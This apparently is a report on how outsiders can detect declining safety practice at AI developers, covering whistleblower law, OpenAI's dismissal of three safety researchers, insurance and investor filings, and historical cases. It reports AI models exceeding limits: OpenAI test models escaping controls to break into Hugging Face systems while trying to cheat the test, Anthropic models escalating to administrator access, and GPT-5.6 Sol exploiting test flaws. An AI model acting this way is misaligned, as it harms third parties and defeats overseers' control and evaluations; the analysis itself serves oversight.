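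In August 2026 the federal protections were still proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of the protections. Illinois has passed protections, similar to California's, that will start in 2027.

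In China, users can complain to regulators about generative AI services that break the rules, and the Cybersecurity Law covers reports of security breaches. Neither channel clearly covers an employee who warns that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because no binding national rule explicitly addresses that danger.

People outside these places can often send a report but get no protection for it. The European AI Office takes reports through an online form, so an engineer in Hangzhou could tell it about a Chinese model sold in Europe. The directive would not stop her employer from dismissing her, and she might break Chinese secrecy law by sending technical details abroad. California's protections don't cover an American company's staff in London. Those staff may be partly protected by the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who tells the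 authorities about serious risks they learned of while working for the company. But the promise is made to a regulator, so an employee may not be able to enforce it in court.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

None of the American laws clearly protects an employee who talks to a non-profit evaluator, and such contact was central to a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside.

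OpenAI told reporters on 1 October that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later said that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which also includes the researchers' replies. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

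Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak wrote elsewhere that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter says he followed the company policies that existed while OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models *monitorable*, meaning that people can still oversee a model by reading its reasoning. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

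In the letter, Korbak and colleagues mainly warn about the effect on the employees who remain. They argue that if conduct that was normal in September is a reason for dismissal in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A company has to protect its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish details of a personnel case. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe, and some will stop having them.

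Reports about how OpenAI investigated could add to that effect. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are consistent with leaking, but also with ordinary caution about privacy. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

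The dismissals are stronger evidence about $s$ than about $N$. They give an observer little reason to think OpenAI tests its models less, but good reason to find future silence from its employees less reassuring. The petition for slowing the most advanced development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed in July 2026, provides a rough baseline. If only a few dozen signed a similar one next year, that would fit the researchers' warning, though the petition's wording and events in between would also matter.

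The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. The evidence so far suggests that it has not. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

### Checking one person's account

A single report can justify a closer look. The observer should first ask what the person saw directly. "I ran the test and my manager told me to drop it" is much better evidence than "people on that team say tests are being dropped". The observer should then look for documents from the time and for consequences that outsiders could check, such as a danger missing from the next system card.

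Two reports count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If a report is four times as likely when safety practice has eroded as when it has not, one report raises the probability of erosion from 20% to 50%, and a second independent one raises it to 80%. If both people heard the same story from the same colleague, the probability should stay near 50%. News coverage often hides the fact that reports share a source. Constantin writes that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's source is the lawmakers' letter, whose source is The New York Times, so a reader who found all three would still have only one report.

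The employees' warning is fairly strong evidence because they reportedly gave it before the event that bore it out. People who recall their doubts after an accident are less reliable. OpenAI's later work also fits the warning. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, the company said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the intrusion and they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the earlier monitoring could have been much better, although an incident is easier to catch in a replay when the monitors' designers already know what happened. The result is also evidence that monitoring has improved since the intrusion.

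Some people who report problems have a personal grievance, and companies often point to one. OpenAI dismissed the executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't determine whether the allegation is true, but they can still judge her objection to the feature. A grievance gives someone a reason to exaggerate, but it may also finally persuade an honest person to speak. Claims of retaliation need the same care. A British judge dismissed all three claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had punished her for whistleblowing.

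Leaked documents can be genuine and still mislead. If a safety team exchanged 50 messages about a test and expressed alarm in five, someone could create a false impression by leaking only those five. The observer should ask for the rest of the exchange and check whether the company fixed the problem. Companies also release documents selectively. OpenAI gave NPR a memo that supported its position but did not give it the findings of its investigation. A leak may also come from someone other than the obvious suspect. The three researchers deny being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their own work.

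### Channels that exist on paper

A company can set up a hotline and still keep employees from using it. Stubben and Welch, writing for NAVEX Global (2018), said compliance officers at many firms had told them that executives' goal was zero reports. They noted that a company can easily reach that goal if employees don't know about the system or don't feel comfortable using it. They also cited a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

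A reporting channel that is unused or ineffective may be worse than none, because it makes the company look compliant. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) raises this danger. It describes a laboratory experiment on channels in companies that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper calls the usual case. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a hotline that accepts a complaint about a skipped test but leads to no change in the release.

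If a company tells staff to report problems internally first, fewer complaints will reach regulators or the press, and outsiders may mistake that for an improvement. Internal reporting is still often the fastest way to fix a problem, and California requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the person who reported. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that reports under its planned AI safety protocol would all go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee worried about a decision by the Chief AI Officer would be complaining to the person who made it.

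An observer can test a reporting channel without seeing any confidential reports by asking current and former employees whether they know how to use it, whether they may go straight to a regulator, and whether they know of a report that changed a decision. If ten people from different teams can't name the channel, a high score for the written policy should count for very little.

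## Insurance prices and statements to investors

Insurers and investors can lose money if an AI developer they have insured or funded causes a serious accident, so they have a reason to ask about its safety practice. A developer that wants insurance or investment may have to answer questions it would ignore from a researcher. Outsiders rarely see those answers, but they can sometimes see what insurers refuse to cover and what a developer tells its shareholders.

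### How an insurer sets a premium

A *premium* is the price of insurance, usually for a year. Liability insurance pays the claims of people whom the customer harms, and a simplified formula for its price is

$$\text{premium} = p \times L \times s + \text{loading},$$

where $p$ is the chance of an accident in a year, $L$ the damage it would do and $s$ the share of the damage that the developer would legally have to pay. The loading covers the insurer's costs, a return on the capital it holds in reserve, and a margin for not knowing $p$ very well.

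Safety practice mostly affects $p$ and $L$, but the law determines $s$, so a developer with worse safety practice can pay less for cover. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage. A developer in a strict jurisdiction has a 2% chance of an accident each year and would be liable for half the damage, so its cover costs $1 million a year before the loading. A developer in a permissive jurisdiction has a 4% chance but would be liable for only a twentieth of the damage, so its cover costs $0.2 million a year before the loading.

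An observer who knew both liability shares could calculate the 2% and 4% risks from the premiums. But the shares depend on how courts would apply largely untested laws. If the observer guessed that the second developer was liable for a quarter of the damage instead of a twentieth, its premium would imply a risk of only 0.8%, and it would look like the safer developer. Comparing a developer with its own past avoids this problem only while the law stays the same. If the permissive jurisdiction raised the liability share to half of the damage, the second developer's premium would rise tenfold without any change in its safety practice.

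The loading can also change the price. Suppose the insurer holds $10 million in reserve for the first developer's policy and needs a 10% return on it, which brings the premium to $2 million. If a bad hurricane season makes capital scarce and the insurer needs 15%, the premium rises to $2.5 million. The premium would rise by the same amount if the developer cut its testing and its accident risk went from 2% to 3%.

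### What an underwriter would have to see

An *underwriter* decides whether to insure a customer and at what price. Car insurance underwriters can learn from millions of accidents, but there are few AI developers and large claims are rare. If 20 developers each have an independent 2% risk of an accident in a given year, there is a 67% chance that none of them has one. If their risk doubles to 4%, the chance of a year without accidents is still 44%, so it would take many years to detect a decline in safety from claims alone.

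The underwriter would therefore have to examine the safety work itself, including test results, protection against theft and who can stop a release. An annual review would not be enough, since a developer may replace its main model several times during the policy. The price would also have to depend on what the underwriter found, and outsiders would have to be able to see that price.

In the United States, *admitted* insurers, which hold a state licence, generally file their policy wording and pricing rules with state regulators. Researchers can read many of these filings. *Surplus lines* insurers, which take on unusual risks, are mostly exempt from filing.

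### How insurers priced cyber risk

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent because it also covers a new technical risk that depends on how careful the customer is. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) used state filings to study what American carriers covered, what they asked applicants and how they calculated premiums.

According to the abstract of an earlier draft, which Schneier (2017) reproduced in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, many carriers charged a flat rate based on expected loss. Others also considered the customer's revenue or assets, its industry and the amount of cover. Only the more sophisticated pricing rules used security information from applicants' questionnaires. Some carriers had so little claims data that they used competitors' prices to help set their own.

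An insurer that collects information on security may not use it to set the price, which weakens the case for treating premiums as a safety signal. Even if it does, a company's growth can affect the premium more than its security does. Suppose an insurer sets a base price from revenue, then raises or lowers it by up to 20% for security. A developer with a base price of $1 million and the worst security would pay $1.2 million. If its revenue grew until the base price was $2 million, and its security became the best in the industry, it would pay $1.6 million, a third more than before.

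Later experience with cyber insurance was more encouraging, because refusals of cover revealed more about companies' security than prices did. After a wave of ransomware claims, American companies were paying 130% more for cyber cover at the end of 2021 than a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh. Their security had probably not worsened that much, but attackers had improved and insurers had lost money. Many insurers also began to refuse applicants that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Losing cover for this reason showed that a company lacked a specific safeguard, regardless of market conditions.

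The questions cyber insurers ask may not work for AI. Erin Kenneally, the founder of a company that aims to give underwriters evidence on AI risk, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in a high figure, but a strong password policy plausibly does little to stop a model from giving dangerous advice.

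### AI cover in 2026

Many ordinary business insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI, which the law firm Fenwick calls "silent AI" in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* A think-tank found in September that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard (reported in Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Customers may learn whether they are covered only when an insurer disputes their claim.

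Insurers are increasingly adding AI exclusions to policies that did not previously mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no admitted product to replace the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions are spreading through both general liability and professional policies. Without an admitted product, replacement cover has to come from insurers that mostly do not file their pricing rules, so nobody can yet repeat the work of Romanosky and colleagues for AI.

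Some specialists do sell AI cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays out if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, its owner might have a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. Both approaches resemble what someone tracking a decline in safety practice would want, with a baseline and repeated checks, but they mainly serve businesses that use AI. An insurer that checks whether a sales chatbot invents discounts learns little about whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen.

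AI developers have found it hard to buy large amounts of insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another of its sources said the figure was much lower. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A premium for the first few hundred million dollars of losses contains almost no information about the chance of a loss a hundred times larger.

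### Exclusions, limits and required controls

A policy's other terms may be more informative than its price because each concerns something particular. Exclusions list dangers the insurer won't cover, and required controls are practices the customer must follow. The *limit*, the most the insurer will pay, shows how much it will risk on one customer.

An observer needs to know a policy's limit as well as its premium to detect a rise in the price of cover. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for $50 million of cover, and a year later pays $1 million for $20 million. The premium has not changed, but the price per dollar of cover has risen from 2 cents to 5.

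| Change in one developer's cover | How erosion could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| New exclusion for a danger | The insurer no longer trusted the developer's tests or safeguards | The insurer excluded that danger for all its customers |
| Lower limit | The insurer expected larger or more frequent claims | The insurer had less capital, or the developer wanted to save money |
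| Insurer drops a required control | The developer could no longer meet it | Rival insurers offered easier terms |
| Insurer refuses to renew | Its inspection found serious problems | It stopped insuring AI companies |

Most of the exclusions in 2026 belong in the last column. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) attributes insurers' interest to the spread of AI through daily life and business. An insurer that adds the same clause to thousands of contractors' policies has not inspected any developer, so a market-wide exclusion has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of erosion. If one insurer excluded biological misuse for one developer but kept covering it for that developer's competitors, a ratio of 2 to 4 might be reasonable.

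Uncertainty can also make insurers withdraw from a business that is becoming safer. Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to build up an American market for AI insurance in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If they worked, fewer policies would exclude AI, but this would be evidence of a better insurance market, not necessarily of better safety practice.

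Vague wording makes exclusions harder to interpret. Many apply to harm "arising out of" the use of AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft a safety notice that contains a mistake, a court may have to decide whether a resulting injury arose out of AI. Until courts settle such questions, two insurers may use the same clause to refuse different claims.

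### What developers tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks, and in many countries investors can sue if the description is false or leaves out something important. The risk of a lawsuit makes a listing document more reliable than a press release. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to mention every danger they can think of, because a warning helps defend the company if the danger occurs.

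Anthropic filed its listing document, a Form S-1, on 26 October 2026 and listed in November. Its risk section has 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But length is a poor measure of danger, since the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400 words.

Anthropic warned in the filing that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, which is close to a definition of a growing safety deficit. The company also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result", Nolan reported. These warnings are serious, but none shows that Anthropic has become less careful. The first and third describe what might happen,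 and the second describes a change in the models. A developer with sound practice and good lawyers would include all three, so they don't distinguish it from one whose practice has eroded.

Specific facts about the past deserve more weight. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that in one case a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. The incidents show that its test environments had a weakness, but not that the environments had become weaker over time.

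A change from "may" to "has" between two filings is therefore worth looking for. American courts have given companies a reason to make this change. In 2021 an appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, which had discovered a security flaw in its Google+ social network and then told them that its risks had not materially changed.

Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic was. Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both could be right, since Anthropic listed extreme risks that other companies omit but described them in the restrained language of a prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects more fundamentally that the filing covers harm that could cost Anthropic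 money but leaves out much of the harm its products could do to everyone else. The premium formula has the same limitation, since damage for which the developer is not liable does not affect the price.

Filings are better at showing who has power inside a company, which the baseline needs for its entry on authority to stop a release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If a later filing showed that the trust could elect fewer directors, an observer could record a definite loss of independent oversight.

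A company can revise the same document within weeks. Anthropic filed a third amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November. An observer can compare the versions sentence by sentence, as Zhu did with safety frameworks, and then check them against later annual reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission will not have checked the statements. Anthropic had to state on the cover that the Commission had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

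Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and its Chinese competitor MiniMax listed the next day. Hong Kong makes directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus, so outsiders now have documents from both developers that carry more legal weight than a blog post. DeepSeek is private and has published nothing similar. But the disclosure rules concern risks to investors, which for Z.ai include its losses, its need for scarce computing power, Chinese content rules and American export restrictions. A company could describe all of these accurately without revealing whether it tests its models for biological misuse. Hong Kong also requires listed companies to publish annual reports and reports on environmental, social and governance matters. Changes in what Z.ai reports about safety from year to year should be more useful than the first prospectus.

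Share prices are unlikely to help detect declining safety practice. The danger of AI is not among investors' main worries, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that the danger might even favour AI companies, because customers would have to spend money on defending against it. A developer's shares could therefore rise on news that its models had become more dangerous.

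A standard warning in a filing can mean more if the company later acts on it. Anthropic told investors that it might delay a model for further testing, even if this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). About a month later it delayed training its next model, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* The delay is much better evidence than the warning that safety concerns can still slow the company down, because Anthropic gave up nothing by issuing the warning.

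### Self-insurance, selective answers and subsidiaries

A developer can avoid an outside insurer's judgement by insuring itself. Large companies often do this through a *captive*, an insurance company that they own. The use of captives is already growing fast for the physical risks of AI data centres (Naik, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*), and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had considered one. The premium a developer pays to its captive stays within the group, so it doesn't show how an outside insurer would price the risk. If an outside insurer was about to exclude a danger or demand an audit, moving to a captive would remove that evidence too. But a careful developer may have no alternative when insurers will not offer enough cover, and a company that pays for its own accidents has a strong reason to prevent them. An observer should therefore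 record the move as lost information and give it little weight as evidence that safety practice is improving or declining.

Developers that do buy insurance can give underwriters answers that are true but misleading. For example, a company that tests one model in ten for biological misuse could say that it tests models for biological misuse. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers alleged that the authentication protected only the company's firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The threat of losing cover discourages false answers, but Travelers discovered the problem only after a ransomware attack.

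Shopping around lowers a developer's premium even if every answer is honest. Suppose five insurers independently estimate a fair premium, and their estimates vary around the true value of $1 million with a standard deviation of $0.2 million. The lowest of the five will be about $0.77 million on average. A developer that accepts it pays a premium that understates its risk by almost a quarter, and one that approaches more insurers will look even safer.

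A subsidiary abroad can reduce liability without making anyone safer. If the developer with a 2% risk released its model through a foreign subsidiary that would have to pay only a twentieth of the damage, the premium would fall from $1 million to $0.1 million. Courts sometimes hold a parent company responsible, so the saving may be smaller. The observer should still check which company holds the policy and whether that company also develops the model.

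### The best case for insurance

Insurance would be more useful if developers had to pay for each other's accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a *mutual* insurer, owned by the companies it insures. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. If five members shared a $100 million claim equally, each would pay $20 million, so four competitors with expert knowledge would have a reason to object when the fifth cut its testing. Dattani co-founded AIUC, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but members would have this incentive regardless.

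American nuclear power stations already have a mutual insurer, which considers safety ratings from an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, when it sets premiums. The institute keeps each station's rating confidential, partly so that operators will be candid with its inspectors. A similar insurer for AI companies might therefore improve safety practice without giving outsiders any new evidence about it.

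Insurance also has a drawback called *moral hazard*, where people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Romanosky and colleagues raised this problem in slides on their cyber research, and asked whether insurers could tell risky customers from safe ones. A mutual that could not would charge careful and careless developers the same, giving the careful ones a reason to leave.

A mutual's prices would track safety practice only if its members faced similar liability and bought the same cover, inspectors had access to unreleased models, and rules stopped members from leaving as soon as their premiums rose. The law would also have to make developers pay for a large share of the harm they cause. Sellers suggests that Anthropic's position on liability may matter more to insurers than its decision to delay training.

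The mutual could then help outsiders without revealing test results by publishing each member's premium per dollar of cover as a multiple of the members' average. These multiples would stay the same if a catastrophe elsewhere doubled every premium. If one developer's multiple rose from 0.8 to 1.3 in a year when its liability had not changed, outsiders could ask why the insurer it shares with its competitors now judged it riskier than them.

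## How such indicators did where the truth later came out

The best reason to trust an indicator is that it was right before the truth came out. There have been few chances to check this with AI developers, but outsiders in other fields have spent decades judging organisations and governments that control most of the evidence about themselves.

### A falling injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Yet the refinery's best-known safety figure, its rate of recorded injuries, had looked excellent. In July 2004 its managers had reported a "best ever" rate to a senior BP executive, according to the final report of the CSB, the US federal board that investigates chemical accidents.

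Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents. *Process safety* is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, which injure people less often but can kill many at once. Suppose a refinery has 98 ordinary injuries in a year and two from leaks and fires. If a campaign about ladders and seat belts cuts the ordinary injuries to 70 while injuries from leaks and fires triple to six, the total still falls from 100 to 76.

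The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The CSB found that BP executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates. It concentrated on sites where they were high and made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

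Other figures, however, suggested safety problems. Leaks and spills at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. That increase is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. More complete reporting could have raised the count, but the refinery warned in its own 2005 plan that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The share of process safety tasks that managers completed fell from 95% to 79% after BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses. In an industry benchmark, the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for keeping its equipment available.

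Outsiders could see some of the trouble, including three deaths in 2004 and a fire that did $30 million of damage. But BP held the leak counts, which would have been the best warning. BP also recorded five of eight earlier incidents involving the same disposal system as environmental releases, and investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. On 15 March 2005, a plan for the refinery included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

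The investigators already knew about the explosion when they looked for warnings, so they may have made the danger seem more obvious than it was. The Baker panel assessed BP's refineries as they were in 2006 and concentrated on their deficiencies. It did not try to establish the cause of the accident.

An AI developer's equivalent of the injury rate is how often a released model refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how well the company contains its unreleased models.

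### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official American laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, funded by the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel vehicles and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third vehicle, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit.

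Software in the Volkswagens detected laboratory tests and fully ran the emission controls only during them. The company first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for an update, but California's regulator retested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

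The software could not recognise the road test as a test, so the road test revealed emissions that the laboratory had missed. The BMW showed that a diesel vehicle could meet the limit on those roads, which made it harder for Volkswagen to argue that the limit was unrealistic because of hills and traffic.

The main criticism is that three vehicles are a very small sample, and high emissions on the road do not prove cheating. Another study by the same non-profit found in 2014 that 15 modern diesel cars emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit on the road. Because high emissions were so common in Europe, a bad road result there was much weaker evidence against any one manufacturer. The road test gave good reason to ask why emissions were high, but getting an answer took a regulator that could keep cars off the market. An outsider who finds a similar gap in a model's behaviour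 may never get an answer in a permissive jurisdiction.

### Inspecting other countries' ships

A ship follows the safety rules of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries register foreign owners' ships but check them very little. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a 1982 agreement, port authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships and detain those too dangerous to sail. An inspector can see whether the lifeboats work, even if the ship's certificates suggest that it is sound. Port authorities can thus measure how well a permissive country supervises its ships without asking that country for data.

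The memorandum has long ranked flags by their detentions over three years. Its traditional method takes 7% as the normal detention rate. A flag with $N$ inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

$$0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645\sqrt{N \times 0.07 \times 0.93},$$

and on the white list if they are below

$$0.07N - 0.5 - 1.645\sqrt{N \times 0.07 \times 0.93}.$$

Flags between the black and white lists are grey. The 1.645 multiplier limits the chance of blacklisting a flag with a normal detention rate by luck to about 5%. With 300 inspections, a flag is black at 29 or more detentions and white at 13 or fewer. A flag with fewer than 50 inspections can't reach the white list even if inspectors never detain one of its ships. The method avoids declaring a country safe on little evidence, and an observer of AI developers should be equally cautious.

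Critics of the ranking point out that inspectors don't choose ships at random. Suppose two flags each have 1,000 ships, 100 of them dangerous. If inspectors board 200 of the first flag's ships at random, they will find about 20 dangerous ones, or 10%. If they board the 200 most suspicious ships of the second flag and find 40 dangerous ones, its rate is 20%, although the fleets are equally safe. Owners can also move a dangerous ship to a better-ranked flag, which changes both flags' records without making the ship safer.

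The closest equivalent for AI is a group of institutes that tests every foreign model sold in its members' markets and publishes the results by country of origin. Most countries have too few developers for a meaningful ranking of countries, so ranking the developers would make more sense.

### Checking growth figures from space

Governments publish their own growth figures, and an autocracy can exaggerate them with little fear that a local newspaper or statistician will object. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared official figures from more than 180 countries with satellite measurements of each country's light at night. Statistics offices don't control the satellites, and light tends to increase as an economy grows.

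Martínez found that a given increase in night-time light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 3% could be reported as about 4%. The pattern was also stronger where governments had more to gain from overstating growth. It appeared only after countries became too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest aid, when looking poor no longer brought them money.

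The main objection is that growth may produce less light in autocracies for reasons other than false reporting. For example, a government might favour heavy industry in cities that are already bright. Martínez tested many such explanations and the pattern held, but nobody can test them all. His estimate also describes autocracies on average and can't show that a particular country lied in a particular year.

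This is the weakest of the four cases as a test of indicators, because in most countries the true figures never came out. But observers of AI could borrow the method by comparing what developers publish about their models' safety with the results of outside tests, and seeing whether the gap is wider for developers whose claims nobody can check.

### What outsiders could see of OpenAI before July 2026

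In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and a main goal was to cheat on the test. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began its inside assessment.

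The table combines OpenAI's account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the outside assessments made before the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| February | A watchdog complains that OpenAI skipped safeguards its framework requires | Yes |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission | No |
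| 3 June | The Future of Life Institute stops collecting evidence for its July index | Yes |
| 26 June | METR reports a record rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI staff let the test continue | No |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, but the leaders handling it don't know how significant the agents' communication is | No |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, then OpenAI discloses its part in it | Yes |

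The July index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad testing. That looks embarrassing in retrospect, though the grade was only a C+. The most useful warning in the document was separate from the ranking. The Future of Life Institute wrote that risks from companies' internal use of their models remained under-examined, and recommended that OpenAI assess them before broad internal use. Part of this gap was visible because OpenAI, alone among the companies, had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use.

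In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

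After the July incident, the group's founder, Tyler Johnson, said that the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had that ability, and asked where the safeguards were (quoted in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). His question was good, but a different model's behaviour in July does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Still, the complaint came closest of the public signals to the actual problem, because it concerned protection against OpenAI's own models rather than against their users.

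### The cheating rate that looked reassuring

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it was to interpret even a large change. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, but warned that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

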